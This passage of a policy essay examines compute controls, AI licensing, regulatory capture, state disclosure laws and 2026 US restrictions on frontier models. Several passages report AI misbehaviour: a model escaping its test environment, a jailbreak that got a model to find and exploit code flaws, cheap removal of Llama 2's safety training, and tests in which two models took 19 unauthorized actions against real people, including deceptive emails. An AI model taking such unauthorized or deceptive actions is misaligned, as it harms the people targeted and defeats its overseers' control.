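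These proposals differ greatly in how much power they create. A chip register mostly creates records, which a bad government could misuse but which don't stop anyone from computing, whereas whoever runs a reserve decides who can compute at all. Compute's four properties make both feasible, but feasibility is a much better argument for the register than for the reserve.

### Cloud companies as the regulator's agents

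Most AI developers rent their chips or work closely with a company that owns them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, want governments to use those companies as intermediaries. There are precedents. Airlines check passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding to certain people because the law tells them to, and banks do something similar to stop money laundering. A cloud company would have four jobs:

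- securing models against theft
- keeping records of who uses large amounts of compute
- verifying what customers say about themselves and their work
- cutting off customers who break the rules

Verification would begin with information that cloud companies already collect for billing. They know how many chips a customer has rented, of what type and for how long, so they can calculate the most computing the customer could have done. They also know how the chips are connected. Training a frontier model keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with heavy traffic among them and little to the outside internet, while serving a finished model to the public produces constant outside traffic. A cloud company could ask customers to declare what they are doing, compare the declaration with these patterns, and investigate any mismatch.

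Software has done this fairly well in tests. Researchers used records of more than 3,000 AI jobs from an MIT computing cluster to train a program to distinguish ten kinds of model, and it was right 95% of the time. Heim and colleagues caution that real cloud customers are more varied and that even a 5% error rate may be too high. If a provider has 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 are frontier training runs, and the program gets 5% of each group wrong, it will catch nine or ten of the training runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms will be false. Customers may also disguise their work or split it among several providers, as money launderers split large deposits into small ones. The provider can partly counter this by monitoring how fast a customer computes as well as the total amount.

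A regulator might also want to know whether a developer had run a required safety test, which billing records can't show. Some newer chips have a protected area that can produce proof of what program ran without revealing the program or its data. With this technique, called confidential computing, a developer could prove that it had run the test while keeping its model secret. The technique resembles Szabo's suggestion that users should be able to check remotely what a server is running. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated it for this purpose.

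The intermediaries' lack of independence is an obvious problem. Google and Meta build frontier models on their own chips, Microsoft is a partner of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google are partners of Anthropic. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to companies' internal use, so that they could not avoid the rules by having no outside customers. Sastry and colleagues add that cloud companies should not decide whom to refuse, because they earn money from the customers they accept. The companies would instead carry out a rule set by a government.

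This arrangement is more precise than an export ban, because a cloud company can refuse one job or customer without cutting off a whole country. It would also give a government much finer control over individuals and firms, which is an advantage or a danger depending on the government. It works only if many countries join, since customers could otherwise move to a provider in a country with looser rules.

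### The original case for licences

Most countries let companies sell a product and punish them if it does harm. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why this may not be enough for the most capable models. First, developers may not know what a model can do until after its release (the *unexpected capabilities problem*). Users of earlier language models found, for example, that asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at some tasks. Second, determined users keep finding ways around a model's safeguards (the *deployment safety problem*). Third, models and methods spread quickly (the *proliferation problem*). In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the parameters of a model called LLaMA, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

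Together these make a strong case for acting before release. A fine deters a company only if the company knows it is about to do something dangerous, and a fine can't bring back a model that thousands of people have copied. Anderljung and colleagues propose three building blocks: safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply. Compliance could begin with voluntary certification, move on to inspections and penalties, and end with licences for the riskiest activities.

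A *deployment* licence would work somewhat like approval for a new drug. The developer would have to show that it had assessed the model's dangerous capabilities, let outside experts test it and adopted suitable safeguards, and it could lose the licence later. A *development* licence would come earlier, because someone may steal a model before its release and the company may use it internally for months. Governments less often require permission to develop something, but they do in a few fields. American engineers need a special certificate to test an experimental aircraft, and most people who work with certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the federal government and accept inspections.

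The cloud companies Heim describes would help enforce these licences. An unlicensed developer might ignore a regulator's letter, but it can't train a large model if every cloud company refuses to rent it chips. The licences would not stop a foreign government that has its own chips, which is one reason supporters usually also want export controls or a treaty.

According to *Certified Safe* (2024), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, endorsed licensing before the US Senate in 2023. That year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that would require developers to have risk management, testing and incident reporting to get a licence, and would let regulators audit them. Several contributors to the original paper worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and the paper warns that regulation can strengthen established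 firms.

Anderljung and colleagues were also more cautious than their critics sometimes suggest. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the risk justified, and reserved it for models with evidence of potential large-scale harm where milder rules looked inadequate. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so that condition is now easier to meet. Someone must still decide when the evidence is good enough, and waiting for conclusive evidence would defeat the purpose of acting in advance.

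### The dangers that supporters admit

Sastry and colleagues devote a long part of their paper to what could go wrong, and many of their concerns resemble Buterin's. Monitoring computation could expose private information, since people now do so much of their work, politics and socializing on computers. A government database of AI projects would contain valuable secrets and attract spies. Checks and permissions would slow down an industry that has grown quickly partly because most computing doesn't need approval. Powerful companies might try to use the state's new authority for their own benefit, and a bad government might use it to suppress dissent or entrench itself.

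Proponents also admit that compute controls miss some dangers. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a hundredth of the training compute of a model like GPT-4, so a dangerous specialized model might stay well under any general threshold. Researchers used one chip and $200 to remove most of the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 whose parameters were public.

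Their safeguards mostly keep the controls narrow. Governments should leave consumer devices and small-scale computing alone, and collect as little information as they can, using privacy-preserving technology where possible. They should use controls that act in advance only for harms too large to compensate afterwards, and review the thresholds at least once a year. The law should limit what regulators can demand and give people ways to challenge them, such as judicial review, internal inspectors and protection for whistleblowers.

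These safeguards would answer many objections to a clumsy regulator in a democracy, but they would protect less against a government that wants to abuse its power. Such a government could weaken the courts, dismiss the inspectors and lower the thresholds, and it would inherit the chip register and the off switches. The privacy technology is more promising because a regulator can't misuse information it never receives. Sastry and colleagues recommend putting the safeguards into statute where possible. Safeguards in an executive order would be easier to remove, as a new president showed when he ended Executive Order 14110 on his first day.

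### Equal limits or national advantage

Supporters of chokepoints agree on the tools more than on the goal. Some want limits that bind every country, such as the global pause that Scott Alexander would prefer. Others want controls that keep their own side ahead, as in Aschenbrenner's plan for a decisive American lead.

| Tool | With equal limits | With one side meant to lead |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Shows every country that the others are keeping an agreement | Finds chips on their way to a rival |
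| Restricting supply | Caps or slows the growth of compute everywhere | Denies chips to a rival while the leader keeps building |
| Screening cloud customers | Applies to all large users, domestic and foreign | Applies mainly to foreign users |

Executive Order 14110's identity checks for cloud customers covered only foreigners. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to Americans, because an accident in California would be just as dangerous as one abroad.

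In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject both a voluntary moratorium and an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence first. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. They reject a moratorium because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it and countries could not verify that others had stopped. They reject a Manhattan Project because China could see the site by satellite and would respond before the United States finished.

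Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country seems close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, or one it might lose control of, a rival could corrupt the training run, attack the power supply or, in the extreme, bomb the data center. Data centers are large and visible, which makes them easy to attack as well as to regulate. They want states to strictly control access to high-end chips and dangerous models, so that terrorists and small pariah states can't get them. States would track the chips, perhaps with built-in location features. They also want each great power to strengthen its own economy and army with AI, and to make chips at home.

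In effect, this treats the great powers as equals and everyone else as a proliferation risk. It is a reasonable response to Bostrom's easy bomb, where the number of people with access matters most. It answers Buterin less well, because he worries about what the great powers themselves will do. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss opponents of chip controls as believing that AI already favours defence, but Buterin doesn't assume it does and wants to make it do so. His objection to exclusive control applies fully to Aschenbrenner's plan and somewhat less to the plan from Hendrycks and colleagues, who also oppose a monopoly. It is weakest against equal limits, the only one of these plans that would require a superpower's army to give up chips too.

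## Do licences end up protecting the firms they regulate?

Some of the companies that would need a licence to build frontier AI have asked for regulation, and critics find this suspicious. Sam Altman endorsed licensing in 2023, when OpenAI was ahead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, became a leading advocate of stricter rules in 2026, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is now winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, accuses Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). On the left, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

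These critics worry that a licence would keep out new competitors and do little for safety. That would be regulatory capture, in which a rule or regulator ends up serving the firms it should restrain. Capture can happen under a well-meaning government, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that it need not involve corruption.

### How an industry captures its regulator

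The economist George Stigler's classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argues that an industry usually acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit, because a government can forbid others to compete and companies can't. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an airline in the United States. By 1971, it had not let any new major airline start up since its creation in 1938.

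Voters rarely stop licences from protecting the firms they regulate, because a few companies gain a lot while many people each lose a little. Suppose a rule adds $2 a year to the bills of 50 million AI subscribers, and the resulting $100 million is split equally among four companies. Each company gains $25 million a year and can easily pay lobbyists to defend the rule, while each subscriber loses too little to justify spending an afternoon fighting it.

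Regulators also depend on the industry for knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All of this is true of AI. Officials who realize how little they know ask experts, many of whom work for the companies. Some officials later take jobs at those companies, and the prospect may make them reluctant to offend a future employer. But banning such moves would have a drawback, since companies could easily mislead a regulator that employed nobody with experience of frontier models.

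Compliance costs can protect large firms even if no firm lobbies for the rules. A hypothetical licence that costs every applicant $5 million in tests, staff and legal work would take 0.5% of revenue from a firm earning $1 billion and 25% from a firm earning $20 million. The larger firm might dislike the licence but still benefit from losing a competitor.

The usual reply is to spare small firms with a size threshold. California's SB 53, a 2025 disclosure law, puts its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, a federal bill called FRONTIER would use several tiers. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model. Large developers would also have to hire an auditor to certify that they follow their own published safety frameworks.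 Only "very large" developers would need a licensed private verifier to judge whether their safety practices were good enough.

Much of the worry about costs goes away if only training runs above a compute threshold need a licence. At the rental prices that Sastry and colleagues used, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost over $500 million, so a $5 million licence would add about 1%. Few companies that could afford the run would abandon it because of the licence.

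Delay may matter more than the licence fee. If approval took six months, an established company could keep earning from the models it already sold, whereas a newcomer might have no income until the regulator decided. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold would spare newcomers the wait, but their models could be just as dangerous as those from larger companies. Regulators therefore have to choose between slowing some new competitors and leaving some dangerous models unchecked.

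### What licensing did for midwives and nurses

Other licensed fields offer better measurements than AI does. American states and cities began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), by Anderson, Brown and colleagues, used these differences to estimate that compulsory licences reduced deaths of mothers by roughly 7%. A rule that restricted who could compete therefore also made childbirth safer.

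The rules for nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, are a less flattering example of licensing. Some states let them prescribe controlled drugs on their own, while others reserved this for doctors. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner et al., 2016) found that the stricter rules raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3 to 16%. Under those rules, doctors earned more and nurse practitioners earned less. The study found no sign that the rules affected infant deaths or malpractice premiums. This looks a lot like what Stigler described, although the study measured the rules' effects, not why legislators passed them.

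So licences can save lives or mostly protect incomes, and researchers could tell which because births and check-ups are common. An AI licence would be much harder to judge. If it aims to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened, ten years without one could mean that the licence worked or that nobody needed it. Companies would still know what it cost them and their rivals. Kahn's reply to Sacks, that plenty of industries thrive despite safety rules, is fair but incomplete, because an industry can thrive while its smaller firms disappear.

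### What AI companies have lobbied for

Stigler's theory predicts that the leading AI companies will ask for demanding rules. The experts who watch them lobby mostly expect the opposite. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and other independent groups, mostly in the United States. They asked what companies wanted from AI policy and how they tried to get it. The channels that came up most often were these:

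| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Persuade officials which problems matter, for example by warning that rules would help China win |
| Advocacy | 13 | Hold private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund university research and supply the computing it needs |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts about training data and publicize flattering uses |
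| Status | 7 | Benefit from politicians' wish to be close to admired executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Pay for sponsored articles and co-host events |

Most of the interviewees who discussed outcomes feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three brought up companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those thought it unimportant. One reasoned that AI companies weren't yet making money from their products, so they had little to protect. The other thought barriers to entry mattered little when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many disliked how much influence they had.

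This is useful but limited evidence against the simplest version of the capture story. The sample was small and not random, and nobody in it then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were not yet enforcing rules on such models, so the experts were partly guessing how companies would behave under them. Wei was also a fellow at RAND, whose head had endorsed licensing the year before. One of the answers is now out of date. Anthropic has since had two consecutive profitable quarters, as Karpf notes, so at least one leading company now has profits to protect.

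A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because this costs them almost nothing extra and forces competitors to match them. That explanation fits later events well. A company with this aim would support regulation in public and oppose any rule that went beyond its own practice. Wei and colleagues cite reports that companies that publicly support AI regulation are often much less supportive in private. A current congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI.

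Companies also lobby over the thresholds meant to protect small firms. Interviewees described attempts to weaken the European Union's AI Act by raising its compute threshold and widening its exemption for open-source models. Small firms can capture rules too. Mistral, a French start-up, sought an exemption, and its co-founder Cédric O, a former senior French official, lobbied for a provision that would have spared it from some requirements.

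Most of the money spent on influencing AI policy comes from industry. Wei and colleagues report that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Companies and investors then turned to elections, funding super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. Built In, a technology news site, describes AI super PACs as a way to elect friendly candidates who could block or rewrite bills. The largest, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety bill.

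Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards. After the November 2026 elections, the newsletter *Transformer* judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety ones well. So spending alone did not decide the result, and the leading companies did not all want the same thing. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, and see the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

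This evidence better fits an industry that mostly wants light rules, with a leading company or two willing to accept heavier ones. None of it fits an industry united behind licences to keep others out. The willing companies could still benefit from heavier rules, though a safety law that helps the market leader may also be a good safety law. But the record so far gives more reason to fear rules that are too weak, and companies can get those without any licensing.

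### The lawsuit over a slowdown

The argument about motives reached a court in September 2026, after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on September 12. In the essay, he calls on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. He acknowledges that his company's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture. He argues that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, and that work on preventing risks needs time to keep up with what the models can do. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably the day it was published.

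Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow down together, which would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. As further evidence of coordination, they cite a July statement in which senior staff at several leading companies described the pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by its own choice, and that companies may ask for regulation or even an antitrust exemption.

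To win, the plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, and American courts do not treat similar behaviour by competitors as proof of one. The four executives who praised the same essay might have been accepting an offer, or they might just have agreed with the essay. The timing helps the plaintiffs a little, but the executives made their statements publicly, which would be unusual for a secret cartel.

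AI companies that agreed to slow down together might not escape antitrust law by pointing to the dangers of racing. The National Society of Professional Engineers made much the same argument to the Supreme Court in 1978. It had forbidden its members to compete on price, and it argued that such competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

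Amodei anticipated this difficulty, and his essay asks the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least to permit them, through a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption to begin. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Hawley had co-sponsored a licensing proposal in 2023, so he was objecting to letting the companies make rules together, not to strict rules as such. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

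A waiver's effect on competition would depend largely on what it covered. Talks about how a model escaped its test environment would help every company contain its own models and would reduce competition little. An agreement about when to release new models would be much closer to a cartel. It could save the companies a lot of money and would tend to preserve their current ranking, with Anthropic first.

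Such an agreement would be a fragile cartel, though, because companies outside it would not have to slow down. Meta and the Chinese laboratories are not among the defendants. If four companies slowed down together, they would lose part of their lead unless their competitors were also held back, which a licensing regime could do. Critics therefore have more reason to worry about a joint slowdown combined with licences than about either one alone.

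Antitrust law offers little protection against that combination. American courts generally let competitors lobby the government together, even for a law that would hurt their rivals. The four companies might break the law by privately agreeing to slow down, but they could lawfully ask Congress for a licensing regime that slowed everyone and shut out newcomers. The lawsuit targets private coordination, so it doesn't address the capture that Stigler described, which works through legislation.

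### Disclosure without permission

Three American states have tried to avoid the problem by requiring information instead of approval. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. Under SB 53, a company can release a model without anyone's permission. Large developers must publish a framework for reducing catastrophic risks and report certain safety incidents to the state (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, the law's definition of catastrophic harm includes serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

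New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds it close enough to California's law that developers face little extra work. The similarity matters for capture because fifty different sets of rules would favour companies with large legal departments.

A disclosure law creates much less power for an established company to capture than a licensing law does. An official without the power to refuse a model can't keep a competitor off the market, however friendly he is with the market leader. The worst a captured office can do is ignore the reports or demand pointless ones. Failures are also harder to hide, because outsiders can read the published frameworks and compare them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* makes a similar proposal,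 in which companies would publish the case for their models' safety so that scientists and the public could criticize it.

John Bailey defends mandatory transparency from a conservative position in *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026). He considers it the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This resembles Buterin's complaint that regulation fits the present too closely. If companies change how they build AI, a requirement to publish their tests may still work, but a rule that names specific tests probably won't.

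In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) see disclosure as a way out of a dilemma. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, since they have much of the expertise, and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. The resulting evidence should then help legislators write better rules. Ziosi and colleagues say outright that SB 53 should not be the last word, and on this view disclosure laws may well lead to stricter ones.

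The main drawback of disclosure is that it doesn't stop a dangerous release. If a company truthfully reports that its next model could help someone build a biological weapon, SB 53 gives California no general power to block the release. The original argument for licences, that a fine can't bring back a copied model, applies to reports too. Amodei himself argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that transparency laws and export controls were not enough.

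### Capture under a disclosure law

Companies also influenced these laws. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 and that legislators gave up provisions on safety and liability. New York's bill originally required companies to have reasonable safety protocols, but before signing it the governor negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest bills failed while modest ones that match industry practice became law.

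That is roughly what the former staffer in Wei's study predicted. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as models that Congress should adopt. Companies are more likely to support a law that requires little of them, though their support doesn't make a law bad, and a national standard would spare everyone some paperwork.

SB 53 requires frameworks but sets no minimum standard for them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could in effect declare that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" and still comply. It could also drop a promise by publishing a new policy. Public embarrassment might prevent the most blatant cases, but it works less well when the promise is technical and few people understand it. The maximum fine is $1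 million per violation, which is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions on one training run.

The reports could become a formality. SB 53 makes large developers send the state quarterly summaries of their risk assessments even when nothing has changed. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* generally approves of the law but warns that these filings will bury the important facts unless the state analyses them well. The state would need people who can tell a serious assessment from a hollow one, and such people are scarce and expensive to hire.

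AI policy experts also move between policy research, AI companies and government. One of the writers and advisers listed in the Carnegie report on SB 53 has since gone to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and a third to the California office that receives incident reports. The report discloses these moves, and they don't show that anyone shaded a recommendation to please an employer. The third move also gives California some of the expertise it needs. Still, so few people understand frontier AI policy that the same people work on several sides of the regulatory relationship.

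Outside auditors could check the companies' claims without a large government staff, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the law to require them. But auditors may be lenient with the companies that pay them. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, recalls that before the 2008 financial crisis banks paid the credit-rating agencies that graded their securities, and many bad mortgage investments got top grades. An AI auditor that depended on a few large customers would face the same temptation. Lorica prefers the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested products against independent standards. A regulator could also assign the auditors and collect their fees through a general levy, so that no company could reward a lenient auditor with more work.

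Congress could make things worse by replacing state laws with a weak national one. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. A national law that forbids states to go further makes capture easier, because companies need to win over only the federal government rather than several states. This is one of the better arguments for decentralization in this dispute.

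Washington may have options besides disclosure and a government licence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) expects that the industry and the Trump administration could agree on a body like FINRA, a private organization that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. FINRA gets its money and expertise from the industry it regulates, which solves the shortage of both. A similar body for AI might be competent, but if it could also refuse to approve a model, a new company would need approval from an organization funded by its competitors.

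## Can whoever controls access abuse that control?

A regulator that no company has captured can still misuse its power, for example by punishing a critic or demanding favours that no law requires. In June 2026, the United States government restricted the newest models of two AI companies within two weeks, without publishing any test that the models had failed. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had declared one of those companies a security risk after a quarrel over military use. These episodes are directly relevant to Buterin's fear of concentrated power, but they are imperfect evidence about formal gatekeepers, because the country had none for AI models at the time.

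### A voluntary order

In the spring, some officials publicly compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press. President Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, Federal Register, 2026), appeared to drop that idea. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review of the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other "trusted partners", whom the government would help choose.

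Section 3(c) of the order adds that none of this authorizes a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The clause limits only what agencies may do under that section, so they keep their older powers, including export controls. Another clause, standard in such orders, prevents anyone from enforcing the order against the government in court. Critics at Just Security argued that judges would quickly stop any permit scheme that had no basis in statute. But ten days after signing the order, the administration restricted a model without a permit scheme, using its export-control powers.

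### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. It had more safeguards than Mythos 5, a model the company had first offered only to selected users, but the same underlying abilities. On June 12, Anthropic received a government letter forbidding any foreign national to use either model. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the order came from the Commerce Department and covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which is why the order could apply to foreign employees in San Francisco. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

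RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* cites concern over "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security as the legal ground. That phrase comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control such technologies. The act also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency actions.

The government's reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to bypass its safeguards, but its letter gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as little more than asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic says other public models could find without a jailbreak. The law firm Steptoe adds that in one case Fable also showed how to exploit a flaw, which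 makes the worry somewhat more serious than Anthropic's account suggests.

Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier company could release anything. It had an interest in saying so, but it is probably right that every current model has such weaknesses. A stronger defence of the order is that the same weakness matters more in a more capable model. The government never published the evidence outsiders would need to judge whether this weakness was serious enough to justify a recall.

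Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Mythos return to more than 100 American companies and agencies on June 26, and the department lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on June 30. Commerce's AI laboratory had tested a new safety filter for Fable. Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities early access to future models and to assign research teams to the government's security concerns, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. No law required these promises, though they look sensible. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, and that later ones may concern what a model is allowed to output.

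### Twenty approved customers

In late June, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The request was not an order, and the offices do not appear to have cited any law. OpenAI complied, and about 20 companies got access on June 26. The government kept the list private, and Steptoe notes that other companies had no way to apply. OpenAI objected that such a process should not become the "long-term default".

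The restriction lasted about two weeks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9.

The government had a case for staggering the release. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, it believed this would let intelligence agencies find threats before criminals and hostile states could use the model. In July, during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including sending deceptive emails. Mythos was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. The institute had turned off important safeguards, so the tests don't show what an ordinary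 customer would have encountered, but they do suggest that the danger was real.

OpenAI could in theory have refused. *Government control of AI has begun*, an article in the AI policy newsletter *Transformer*, discusses a similar White House request to Anthropic. The government had no specific authority to block a release in that case either, and its leverage was the threat of making a poor relationship worse. By late June OpenAI had an even clearer reason to comply, because the government had just taken a competitor's product away from hundreds of millions of people.

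### The rulebook that stayed private

The agencies finished their voluntary framework by the August deadline, and the White House declined to publish it. The framework was not classified, but an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said this did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the administration had still not released the document in October.

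Outsiders know about the framework only from leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies would review each model, which the company would keep in a high-security environment with limited access for its own staff. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most. This may also push customers toward closed models that appear to have government approval.

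Both free-market and left-leaning critics dislike the arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called it a "de facto licensing regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress used nearly the same phrase in the title of *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The best reply, in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, is that any workable system would need a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities, and the order creates one.

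Some secrecy about that benchmark is reasonable, because publishing the test questions would help attackers and let companies train their models to pass. But the government could still publish what counts as failing, who decides, how long a review may take and how a company can appeal.

### Dean Ball's complaint

Dean Ball worked in the White House and helped draft the AI Action Plan before he became a prominent critic of the administration's interventions. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (June 26, 2026), he argues that the supposedly voluntary order had created an involuntary approval system, and that nobody, including the administration, knew which safety measures would be enough for a company to pass.

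Ball's description was close to the truth in practice, because a company deciding whether to launch a powerful model at the end of June would have been reckless to ignore the government's wishes. The arrangement was not strictly a licensing regime, since Anthropic released Fable without asking permission and no law required OpenAI to wait for approval. At the time, Ball was about to join OpenAI, one of the companies affected. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* notes that he presented the essay as his own view.

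Ball also worried about money. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, he wrote that a company recovers much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period were five months, a two-week delay would use up almost a tenth of it. Investors in data centers also expect to serve a global market, not 100 approved companies. Ball thought the government's approach would break the industry within three to six months, but both restrictions ended within days of his essay, so his prediction was never tested. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Mowshowitz agreed with most of Ball's diagnosis but expected the White House to relent because continued refusal would do too much harm.

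Ball's remedy is to regulate companies rather than individual models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) had made the case for this a year earlier. Congress would start from the state disclosure laws and require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. Private auditors would check that they do, including in how they manage the use of AI to build better AI. The government would certify the auditors, much as it licenses accountants, and security agencies would keep running their own tests. Elected institutions would decide how much safety to require, and technical bodies would work out how to measure it.

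Ball's plan would give an administration fewer occasions to approve or reject a particular model. But qualified auditors would be as scarce as the experts that state disclosure offices need. The plan alone also would not have stopped the Fable order, because the Commerce Department would keep its export powers unless Congress limited them too. A company with a perfect audit could still receive a similar order.

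### The Pentagon and a supplier that set conditions

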